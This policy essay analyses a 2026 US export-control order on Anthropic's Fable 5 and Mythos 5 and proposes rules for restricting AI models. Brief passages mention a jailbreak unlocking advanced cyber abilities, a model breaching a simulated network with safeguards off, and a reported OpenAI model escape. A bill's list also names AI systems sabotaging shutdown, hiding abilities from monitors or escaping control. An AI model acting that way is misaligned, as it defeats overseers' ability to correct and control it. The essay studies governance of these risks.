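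That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws together. One of CNBC's sources said Gold Eagle would give the White House approval over which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said all testing and meetings were voluntary.

There is firm evidence that officials helped choose the partners in June. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had a list of approved organisations attached, and OpenAI said publicly that it had shared its partners' names with the government. The claim that this had become a permanent system rests on CNBC's unnamed sources. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presents the new approval requirement as fact, which goes further than the evidence. The denial is consistent with a less formal arrangement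 in which a company makes the final decision but never includes a partner that officials dislike.

Roytburg and Nolan report that critics warn a system with no published criteria and no appeals lets the government discriminate between companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained of "just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out." An official could grant a place on the list to reward a donor or deny one to punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell either from an honest judgement about security. Companies that suspect favouritism may also keep quiet. Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США* summarises a Politico report that AI companies were afraid even to ask the White House for clearer rules, in case it responded with export controls.

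Leaving the choice to developers is also a problem, because they have a commercial reason to favour major customers. CNBC notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often included such customers in their early programmes. But the organisation that most needs a model may not be a large customer. For example, three volunteers might maintain a file-compression program that 2,000 hospitals use. If they had early access and found a serious flaw, one repair could protect all of those hospitals. But if they spend almost nothing on AI and know nobody in Washington, neither a sales department nor a government official is likely to think of them.

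A partner list limited to companies that run critical infrastructure would also exclude most independent researchers. RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so that they can help developers find jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Foreign organisations did worst in June, when every organisation on the Mythos 5 list was American, according to Chatham House.

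Published eligibility rules would help all of these groups. A rule could admit any organisation that maintains software on which at least ten hospitals, power companies or water companies depend, keeps its accounts secure, and agrees to repair or report the flaws it finds. The three volunteers could apply under this rule, and an official who refused them would have to say which condition they failed. Allied governments could vouch for applicants in their own countries, because American officials would find those applicants hard to check.

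Such rules have drawbacks. A front company for a foreign intelligence service could arrange to meet the conditions, so officials would still need the power to refuse applicants on the basis of secret intelligence. Reviewing thousands of applications would also take staff and time, and early access loses value with every week an applicant waits. The government could start with the organisations it already knows and reserve some places for unfamiliar applicants.

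### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had classed as Critical. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company planned to widen access to the restricted functions through Daybreak.

This restriction applies only to particular tasks and users. A translator in Lisbon can use Astra for her work but not to break into a network, and a security team can seek access to the stronger functions. In June, both would have lost all access to Fable. OpenAI's approach also avoids checking everyone's nationality, because the company needs to verify only the people who want the restricted functions. The British government told ITPro that UK AISI was able to test Astra before its public release.

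The approach depends heavily on the safeguards. Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network when they were switched off, so a universal jailbreak could give anyone much of what OpenAI reserves for its testers. Officials who doubted the safeguards would have reason to ask for a delay or a smaller release. OpenAI also chooses the testers itself, and a small security firm it turns down may have no more recourse than one the government leaves off a list.

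## Explaining the restriction without disclosing secrets

The public first learned of the June order from Anthropic, which posted a statement on the night of 12 June. By the next day, a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). If Anthropic had said nothing, its customers would have known only that two models had stopped working.

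Officials who restrict a model for security reasons can't publish everything they know, because some of it would help the people they are trying to stop. But customers and voters also want to know things that are rarely secret, such as which rule the government applied and when the restriction will end.

### Why governments owe reasons

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed testing policies that affect other people's rights by asking whether the people in charge could announce the principle they are acting on. The policy is unjust if announcing the principle would defeat their purpose, or would turn everyone against them because the principle threatens everyone. One of Kant's examples is a state that breaks its promises whenever its survival seems to depend on doing so. If it announced this principle, no other state would want it as an ally.

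Kant's test applies to the principle behind a decision, not to every fact behind it. A government can announce that it restricts models that would help foreign armies break into power stations, and the restriction will still work. It could hardly announce that it restricts the models of companies that criticise it. Under the test, a government can therefore keep its evidence secret, but rarely its criteria. Kant also warned that passing the test doesn't prove a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. Such a government might pass even if it openly claimed the right to switch off any model it disliked.

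The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that people can't follow a rule they don't know. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is keeping his rules secret. Fuller accepted that few citizens read most laws, but he wanted governments to publish them anyway so that those few could criticise them and notice when officials ignore them.

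Fuller's argument supports publishing the text of a restriction. In June, companies that had built Fable into their own products had to rely on press reports and Anthropic's statement to work out what the order required. Some of what they read was wrong. The blog Tutorial of Life (2026) said the letter did not name a regulation, but lawyers later reported that it cited section 744.22(b).

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that officials must do more than publish rules. They also owe the people bound by a decision reasons that those people can understand and assess. An official who says that the evidence is convincing but nobody may see it gives the public nothing to assess. Gutmann and Thompson allow secrets, provided the public can debate what kinds of things officials keep secret. In later work, they also accept that citizens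 often have to rely on experts, but say that citizens need some independent reason to trust them. For a restricted model, that reason could be a published test by CAISI or a statement from members of Congress who have seen the evidence.

Explanation also has a practical benefit, since officials can be wrong about a model and its developer may have the facts to correct them. If officials had told Anthropic on 12 June exactly which Mythos-level task they thought the bypass unlocked, Anthropic could have tried the task that afternoon and shown them the result.

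### The case for saying less

An explanation can also help attackers. If officials describe a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can try it.

An explanation can also expose a source. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a foreign company tells American intelligence that her employer has been using Mythos through a borrowed account, which perhaps four people know. If a public notice names the company and gives the dates, the company might work out who talked. Even if she comes to no harm, the next potential source may keep quiet.

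Notices that are harmless individually can reveal a pattern together. If five restrictions in two years all concern models that can attack the same type of factory controller, a foreign military will guess that American factories depend on that controller and can't easily repair it. When officials regularly explain restrictions, refusing to explain one also reveals to an adversary that it involves something sensitive.

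Explaining a restriction also takes time. Before officials can release a classified document, they may need approval from every agency whose information it contains. If officials were right about Fable, attackers could collect working exploit code during the hours spent on wording.

An explanation that leaves out the secrets may also mislead people, because officials may give the reason that is easiest to publish instead of the one that decided the matter. In June the public argument was mostly about the jailbreak, although officials reportedly acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. A notice that mentioned only the jailbreak could have been accurate, but Anthropic would have spent its time answering the wrong concern.

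These are good reasons to withhold particular facts, but not to publish nothing at all. Announcing when a restriction will end, for example, doesn't identify an informant. The argument about time is much weaker a week after a shutdown than on the same afternoon. Official silence about the bypass in June also protected very little, because Anthropic had already described it in general terms on 12 June.

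### What each audience needs

The developer needs the most detail, and needs it first, because it is the one that can repair the model. Telling Anthropic how a jailbreak of Fable works adds little risk, since Anthropic knows Fable better than anyone. Intelligence about a customer is more sensitive, but the developer can't cut off a customer that officials refuse to name. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) proposes that officials give developers a written explanation of their evidence, their reasoning and the standard they applied, with only narrow redactions. Officials can show classified material to employees with security clearances, though AI companies have few such employees.

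Congress can receive the secret evidence through committees whose members and staff are cleared to read it. A committee led by the party opposing the president has more reason to object to a poor explanation than a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

Allied governments need technical findings early enough to protect their own networks, because a jailbreak that endangers a hospital in Ohio also endangers one in Leeds. They also need to know that their defenders are about to lose a tool. Washington can share both through existing intelligence channels. It may have to hold back information supplied by a third country, since intelligence services normally expect to be asked before others pass on their information.

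Users mainly need practical facts. A company that wrote its payroll software with Fable will want to know whether the software is safe. If officials cite only "national security", the company can't tell whether the model is defective or whether officials are worried about what other people might do with it. The company should check its code immediately if the model is defective, but otherwise it only needs a different model for a while.

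To judge whether officials restrict access fairly, the public needs the criteria, the main reason for each restriction in plain words, and a record of past decisions. The record lets people question possible favouritism that a single notice can't show, such as eight out of ten notices concerning the same company. De Mooy suggests annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

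Published tests would give the public independent evidence. De Mooy mentions a report that, within days of Executive Order 14409, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI did publish its findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI that summer, so any such instruction had exceptions. Findings on American models would be more useful to people trying to judge a restriction on an American company.

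### What officials can keep secret, and for how long

A full explanation has six parts:

- criteria: what makes a model too dangerous for the public;
- evidence: the tests, reports and intelligence about this model;
- reasoning: why the evidence justifies this measure and not a milder one;
- scope: which models and users the restriction covers;
- duration: when it ends;
- remedy: what the developer or a customer can do about it.

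| Part | What secrecy can justify withholding | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Test items and exact pass marks | While the test is in use |
| Evidence | The working details of a jailbreak | Until developers have blocked it |
| Evidence | Anything that would identify a source | While the source is at risk, possibly for decades |
| Reasoning | Steps that would reveal the withheld evidence | As long as the evidence itself |
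| Scope | The name of a suspected spy or criminal | While surprise is useful |
| Duration | Nothing | – |
| Remedy | Nothing | – |

The first row only partly matches the government's current approach, because the government has classified the whole benchmark. De Mooy draws a similar line for reviews, arguing that classification should protect specific technical findings but not a review's existence, length or outcome.

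Whether to disclose a restriction's scope is the hardest question to settle with a general rule. If officials ask a developer to close one account because they think its owner works for a foreign intelligence service, publishing the name would warn the owner and perhaps ruin an innocent person. But nobody can keep a restriction on hundreds of millions of users secret, and they need to know its exact terms to obey it.

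There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret only while it works. The details of Amazon's technique became much less useful to attackers once Anthropic's new classifier blocked it. If the technique works on other companies' models, those companies need time to fix them. Officials should then set a deadline for publication so that the public doesn't have to wait for the slowest company.

For evidence that must stay secret longer, the government could copy a method Anthropic used for unrepaired software flaws. Officials would publish a cryptographic hash of the evidence file on the day of the restriction, and an inspector or judge could check the file against it two years later. The hash wouldn't show that the evidence was sound, but it would stop officials from justifying the restriction with evidence they found afterwards.

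### Public rules for secret decisions

American intelligence agencies already explain some of their secret decisions in general terms. When they find an unknown flaw in software, they can tell its maker, who will fix it, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The White House published the policy and process for making this choice on 15 November 2017, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. It did so after critics alleged that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld. The published documents name the National Security Agency as the body that runs the process.

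The charter lists the agencies that take part and the questions they consider, including how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. This is a good precedent for publishing the criteria for restricting a model, because the government faced much the same conflict and published its criteria without revealing any flaws. But the individual decisions stay secret, so the charter is not a precedent for explaining a particular restriction, and outsiders still have almost no way to tell whether the agencies apply it as written.

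Export controls on encryption are a more exact precedent. De Mooy points out that the government published thresholds such as key lengths but kept its methods of assessment classified. A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A company could see which rules applied by counting the bits in its product's key. But in the 1990s, the government readily allowed exports only with short keys of about 40 bits, so anyone could guess that the NSA could break such codes. Officials evidently accepted revealing this much in order to give companies a usable rule.

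During the same dispute, officials often argued that critics would agree with them if they could see the classified evidence. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the question. Thirteen of its committee's sixteen members obtained security clearances. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the committee concluded that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information, though it accepted that such information could matter in particular operations.

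That conclusion applies well to thresholds for AI models. Citizens don't need to read intelligence reports to discuss whether a model that can attack a power grid should go on general sale. The conclusion applies less well to a single order like the one in June, because whether a particular group had gained access to Mythos is the sort of operational fact that the committee set aside.

### What courts make governments disclose

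In the leading American case on a particular security decision, the president ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a US Navy site in Oregon. Before the order, Ralls had met officials from the committee that reviews foreign investment, answered their questions and argued its case, but nobody had shown it the evidence against the purchase.

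In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Ralls's meetings with officials were not enough, because the company could not address the government's concerns without knowing what they were. Officials must at least tell the affected party what action they are taking, give it access to the unclassified evidence they relied on and let it respond. They can withhold classified information, but a strong interest in national security doesn't entitle them to withhold the rest. The court ruled for Ralls even though it was not sure that a fairer procedure would have changed the president's decision.

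Courts rarely second-guess a president on national security. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) explains that the judges could hear the Ralls case because the company challenged the procedure, not the president's judgement about the danger.

If, as Anthropic says, officials gave no details of the threat in their calls with the company on 12 June, the calls resemble those meetings and would not alone satisfy the rule in *Ralls*, assuming it applied. Amazon's findings were probably unclassified, since Amazon is a private company. If so, officials could have handed over whatever they had. They could also have produced an unclassified summary of what the NSA had checked.

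The government could answer that Ralls owned its projects outright, whereas nobody has a general right to export, so a licence requirement may not take away anything that due process protects. In an emergency, officials could also argue for giving the evidence only after the shutdown. The court in *Ralls* did not decide whether executive privilege, which protects some confidential advice within the government, also covers unclassified documents. A law firm's article on Mondaq reports that the government later produced unclassified documents in the case. Even if Anthropic had won on all these points, its customers and the public would have gained no right to see anything.

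European judges have gone further in dealing with secret evidence. In October 2001 the United Nations placed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism sanctions list at the request of the United States, and the European Union froze his funds. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the authorities had to tell him their grounds when they made the decision, or as soon as possible afterwards. They didn't have to warn him beforehand, because he could then have moved the money.

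The court's second judgment in the dispute (2013, reproduced on BAILII) requires "individual, specific and concrete reasons" for the measure. If the person objects, the authority must support at least one sufficient reason with evidence, and the person does not have to disprove the reasons. The authority may withhold secret evidence from the person but cannot cite secrecy as a reason to withhold it from the judges. The judges then decide whether the secrecy is justified, and may consider disclosing a summary. If they find that it isn't justified and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence to the person, they judge the measure without it.

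Kadi won his challenge to EU sanctions in *Commission v. Kadi*. According to a journal's summary of the case, most of the reasons given for sanctioning him were specific enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced any evidence for them. The European Commission had received only the UN's summary of reasons, not the evidence behind it. A commerce secretary who restricted a model on the NSA's word, without seeing the agency's test results, would have the same difficulty in such a court.

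Under the *Kadi* judgments, an authority can impose a measure before giving its reasons, because the measure may depend on surprise. To keep the measure in place, it must first give the person its reasons and hear their answer. Under a similar rule, Commerce could have sent its letter on 12 June and its reasons a few days later. But before Lutnick decided on 26 June to let selected partners use Mythos 5 and keep Fable 5 restricted, he would have needed to give Anthropic his reasons for the remaining restrictions.

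When evidence is secret, British courts often require a gist, which is a summary of the allegations without the sensitive details. In closed hearings, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees all the evidence and argues for the excluded person, but generally can't discuss the secret part with them. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered control orders, which limited where terrorism suspects could go and whom they could meet. It ruled that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their advocate effective instructions. If the government thinks disclosing that much is too dangerous, it has to stop relying on the allegation.

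The right to a gist has limits. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to require one for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. The stakes for him were lower than for someone confined to his home for most of the day. It isn't obvious whether a company that has lost its main product would be entitled to a gist.

A gist can be short and still useful. In the invented case of the engineer, officials could tell Anthropic that a foreign company had reached Mythos through an approved customer's account in May. That wouldn't identify the engineer, but it would let Anthropic search its May records for unusual use.

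### A one-page public notice

These precedents suggest a short notice that a government could publish on the day it restricts a model. It would contain:

1. the models, and when the restriction starts;
2. who loses access and who keeps it;
3. the legal power, with the text of the order attached;
4. the published criterion that the model met;
5. the danger, meaning what somebody could do with the model that they couldn't do before;
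6. the kinds of evidence, such as a test, a company's report or intelligence, and who checked it;
7. the milder measures that officials considered, and why these were not enough;
8. the end date, and what would end the restriction sooner;
9. how the developer and its customers can object;
10. what the notice leaves out, why, and when officials will reconsider publishing it.

The last item addresses misleading explanations. Officials who can't reveal a reason can still say that an unpublished reason mattered, so that nobody mistakes the published part for the whole. Item 6 would have the same benefit in a dispute like the one in June, because a reader who knew that intelligence was part of the case would not expect the argument about the jailbreak to settle everything.

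The table shows the notice filled in for the June order. "Public on the day" means information that was public by the end of the night of 12 June. Almost all of it came from Anthropic. The last column lists what the government had apparently still not published by December.

| Item | Public on the day | Came later | Apparently never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models and start | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, immediately | – | – |
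| 2. Who loses access | All foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff | Exemption for more than 100 American institutions on 26 June | How officials chose the institutions |
| 3. Legal power | National security export controls | The two legal grounds and the main clause, from people who saw the letter | An official copy of the letter |
| 4. Criterion | Nothing | Nothing | Any threshold that the models had crossed |
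| 5. Danger | A jailbreak of Fable 5, as Anthropic understood it | Sacks's post about the jailbreak; the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence | Which danger decided the matter |
| 6. Evidence | Anthropic's description of a demonstration | Amazon's role; Anthropic's own tests | The NSA's findings; any evidence of Chinese access |
| 7. Milder measures | Nothing | Officials' claim that they first asked for a repair or a withdrawal | Why Mythos's known customers could not keep it |
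| 8. End | Nothing | No end date in the letter; controls lifted on 30 June | Any planned review date |
| 9. Objections | Nothing | How Anthropic could apply for a licence | Any procedure for customers |
| 10. Omissions | Nothing | Nothing | What officials withheld, and why |

The government supplied very little of this. The first public account of the danger was tentative. In Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026), Anthropic offered "our understanding" of what the government believed. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reported that the letter's concern about Chinese and Russian military intelligence became public three days after the order, because Reuters obtained a copy. Until then, people outside the talks were debating a jailbreak without knowing that the letter gave a different reason.

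Governments should also explain why they lift a restriction. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Customers deciding whether to depend on Fable again would want to know whether the danger had passed, had turned out smaller than officials feared, or remained but seemed acceptable with better safeguards. Anthropic's post about its new classifier suggests that better safeguards were the reason, but that is the company's account.

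On the facts that have since come out, officials could have published something like this invented notice on the evening of 12 June:

> From tonight, Anthropic needs a licence before it lets any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule does not cover US citizens or permanent residents, but Anthropic may have to suspend the service for everyone. We are acting under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, and the full order is attached. A company has shown us a way around Fable's safeguards. We also see a risk that foreign military intelligence services will use both models. We have no sign that software written with either model is unsafe. We are withholding the method until Anthropic has blocked it, and we are withholding our intelligence to protect its sources. Congress's intelligence committees will see both. We asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable and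 could not reach agreement today. This order ends on 26 June unless we renew it and publish our reasons. Anthropic and its customers can send objections to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The notice contains no method, source or test result. It also gives no criterion, because officials had no published threshold to cite. They might object to the sentence about foreign intelligence services, because publishing even a vague suspicion could lead a spy to change accounts. That would be a fair reason to delay the sentence until Anthropic had checked its customers, but it no longer applied once Anthropic had cut off every customer, which it had done by 10 p.m.

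## Time limits, appeals and oversight

An explanation lets people object to a restriction, while a review puts their objection before someone who can read the secret evidence and overturn the decision. Suppose a public notice said that government experts had confirmed that a jailbreak of Fable unlocked Mythos-level abilities, when the experts had mistakenly tested Mythos itself. Readers could not know this, but a judge with access to the classified test report could spot the mistake and lift the order.

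In June Lutnick signed the order, granted the exemptions and decided when the order would end. A court might have ruled on Legion's lawsuit, but the controls ended first. The Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether the danger justified the order, but considers it a serious problem that officials improvised with doubtful powers and "no due process for the affected company". It wants Congress to legislate as soon as possible.

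### Oversight of the June order

In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives asked 12 questions. Besides legal questions, they asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether officials had requested a voluntary fix before the order, according to the copy from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also asked who would decide to restore access, by what criteria, and whether other developers would get similar letters. The members requested a reply by 26 June and suggested a classified meeting if necessary.

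It is unclear whether Lutnick replied. The four members could not compel him to on their own, because that takes a subpoena, and the president's party controlled the committees that could issue one.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the order went through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. This doesn't answer the four members' question about the separate process for identifying an emerging technology under the 2018 Act.

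Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department. If CAISI evaluated the jailbreak before the order, its report would be the most useful document for anyone reviewing the decision. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote the same month that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

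Another Democrat, Ami Bera, questioned whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler, the head of the export-control agency, replied that developers who ignore the path in Executive Order 14409 now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to stop their models from spreading. He thus publicly tied a voluntary testing scheme to the threat of export controls.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The hearing produced the clearest official account of how the department made the decision. But the order had already ended, and a budget hearing could not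 have overturned it.

### Proposals for a review process

Two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, each introduced a bill on 23 July with a co-sponsor from the other party. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm at stake must be more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, about the same as in California's law. The secretary would begin with a provisional order and could replace it with a final one.

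Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary, but only after an incident outside testing. Incidents include an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or escaping control, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lawyers could argue over whether the bill would cover that case, because the break-in began inside a test.

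Under the Atlantic Council proposal, CAISI would assess models, BIS could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding, and the cyber defence agency CISA would supply data on threats. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models. But it wants disclosure and court review for every restriction, whichever law the president uses, and possibly a way for Congress to override restrictions.

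The Foundation for American Innovation argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Without a standard for approval, an appeal is nearly useless because the reviewer has nothing to judge the evidence against.

| Part | Atlantic Council | Center for American Progress | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Broad, ongoing harm | Mandatory disclosure | Imminent catastrophic risk, with facts and main reasons; a preliminary basis is enough for a provisional order | Only a report to Congress on the decision |
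| Notice to the developer | A period set in published criteria | Not specified | Notice and a chance to repair, unless the danger is too imminent | None |
| Expiry | 30 days | Temporary, with no number | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None |
| Renewal | On new evidence | Not specified | On a new finding, for up to 90 days at a time | Not needed |
| Appeal within the government | A process set in published criteria | Not specified | A hearing and a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition within 48 hours, an answer within 5 days |
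| Court review | A statutory standard that courts can enforce | Yes | Final orders only | Yes, on a petition within 60 days |
| Report to Congress | Within 48 hours | Possible override | Within 3 days | Yes, with no deadline |

### How each part works

A written finding commits officials to a reason before they know how others will challenge it. In June the public debate shifted from a jailbreak to foreign military intelligence, so it was hard to tell which claim to test. If the secretary has published test methods relevant to the danger, the FRONTIER Act requires the finding to include an assessment that uses them. The duty does not apply if the secretary has published no methods, which gives officials a reason not to publish any.

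Advance notice lets the developer repair the model or correct a mistake. Under the same bill, officials who skip notice must explain in writing why the danger could not wait, and must soon afterwards offer the developer a chance to make repairs. The order must also state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Anthropic had to find out the conditions and the repair needed through about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

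A restriction with an expiry date ends unless officials renew it. Without an expiry date, it can outlast the danger because nobody gets round to lifting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes an expiry date for the law itself, which would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would make Congress reconsider the emergency power, but an order against a company needs to expire much sooner.

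The Atlantic Council would require new evidence to renew a restriction, which could end one that is still justified. If a jailbreak still works after 30 days, officials may have nothing new to report. The FRONTIER Act instead requires a new finding based on current facts, so officials must check that the danger remains. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. By then an open model may have caught up with the restricted one, if UK AISI's estimates of how far open models lag hold.

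An appeal within the government can be quick, but it has limits. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has ten days to request a hearing before an officer appointed by the secretary. The secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. The bill makes no exception for classified information, though the security agencies would surely ask for one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer petitions the secretary who issued the order, and silence counts as a refusal. An official may correct an honest mistake this way, but is unlikely to admit to a political motive. Both bills give this appeal only to the developer, so a customer such as Legion would have to rely on the developer to use it.

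An appeal to a court puts the decision before judges whom the president can't dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In practice, judges would ask whether officials had considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, rather than decide for themselves whether to restrict the model.

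Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the developer requests a hearing on the day it receives the order, the secretary has 30 days to decide, and the provisional order ends at most seven days later. The developer may therefore wait up to 37 days for a final order it can challenge, or 45 if it requests the hearing late. The June order lasted 18 days, so no court would have had time to review it. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a developer challenge an order immediately in the federal appeals court in Washington, but sets no deadline for a ruling.

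The FRONTIER Act would also be the only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export law to repeat the June order by saying that they were worried about foreign spies rather than a catastrophe. The Center for American Progress would close this gap by applying its conditions whichever legal power officials use.

Reports to Congress matter most in the first weeks, because under the FRONTIER Act the secretary publishes only final orders, and a provisional order could begin and end without the public seeing its text. The secretary must send each order to the commerce and judiciary committees within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. The Atlantic Council would also send the finding to the intelligence committees, which makes sense because they have the most experience questioning secret evidence.

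None of these committees could lift an order. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can override such an order only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The override that the Center for American Progress suggests would therefore rarely succeed if the president opposed it.

### A fast-spreading attack and a disputed flaw

The differences between the proposals become clear when officials have to apply them. In the first hypothetical case, criminals start using a jailbroken model on a Monday morning to shut down hospital computers. They hit 40 hospitals by noon and 90 by evening. Nobody has died yet, and the damage so far is about $30 million.

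Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if he believed an attack was on course to reach the bill's threshold of harm. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and congressional committees would receive a copy within days. The secretary could also set the order to end once the developer installed a particular safeguard, so the model might return within days.

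The Atlantic Council standard also fits, because the harm to 90 hospitals is broad and ongoing. But CAISI would have to write its finding that afternoon, and such a small centre may not have experts on call.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a poor fit for the attack, which hasn't yet killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage. The government could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, which the bill treats as loss of control. But under that reading, a student who tricks a chatbot into writing an essay would also have caused an incident.

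In the second case, a rival company reports that a simple prompt gets a model to list flaws in old software. The developer replies that three other models can do the same. Officials suspect the technique can get the model to do much more than that, but no attack has happened.

The Atlantic Council standard and the AI Kill Switch Act would both prevent a shutdown here. That is the right result if the developer is correct, but if the officials are correct, they have to wait for an attack before acting. The FRONTIER Act lets them act earlier, on a preliminary judgement that a catastrophe is impending. They would struggle to explain why they couldn't give a day's notice, and the developer could use that day to test their claim. A secretary who skipped the notice anyway could keep the model offline for weeks before a court looked at the case.

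The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves the central question of the June dispute open. It covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", so the developer could cite a free model that gives the same help. But the other side could cite the bill's separate exclusion for public information, which counts only sources other than AI models of this kind.

In the second case, officials need the power to order a repair while the model stays on sale. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checking of AI models, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for more tools of this kind, to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, a licensed outside verifier can recommend a repair and tell the government if the developer's response is inadequate. The bill does not directly require the developer to make the repair, although later regulations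 might. An order to fix the jailbreak within ten days or block the affected function would protect the public, and it would do far less harm than a shutdown if the developer turned out to be right.

### Are deadlines and courts too slow?

Neither bill makes officials wait for a judge before an order takes effect, and the deadlines for hearings and reports begin only afterwards. As the hospital case shows, this answers much of the objection a security official might raise, that courts take months to act when attackers need only minutes.

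Paperwork could still distract people who are fighting an attack, especially if the same few experts have to stop it and explain it to Congress. The law should therefore require very little explanation on the first day. The FRONTIER Act gets this about right by requiring a preliminary basis for a provisional order and a full finding later.

More seriously, a judge might restore a dangerous model by mistake. Under the FRONTIER Act, filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order, so the model normally stays restricted while the case continues. This protects the public at the developer's expense, and a small company might not survive 45 days without its only product.

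Congress could reduce that drawback without slowing officials down. It could keep the order in force while a court decides, within a week, whether the secretary had any real evidence of imminent danger. The government would win the hospital case by producing a list of victims, but in the disputed case it would have to produce a test result.

### Would companies stop reporting problems?

Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that develop them, and a company that expects a report to lead to a ban has a reason to withhold it. The Atlantic Council warns that developers may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can trigger enforcement.

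In a hypothetical case, a developer finds a jailbreak in its own model, and a shutdown would cost it $300 million. If it tells the government, there is a 10% chance of a shutdown, so its expected loss is $30 million. If it repairs the model quietly, there is a 6% chance that someone else reports the jailbreak and the government shuts the model down, so its expected loss is only $18 million. But if officials normally gave companies that report promptly a week for repairs, and the chance of a shutdown after a report fell to 3%, the expected loss from reporting would be $9 million. Giving developers the right to make repairs before a shutdown order is therefore fair to them and also encourages disclosure.

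Kessler's remark at the July hearing shows that a threat can also push companies to take part in testing. But a threat is less effective at making them disclose what they know, because officials can see whether a company has submitted its model but not whether it has reported everything its own staff found.

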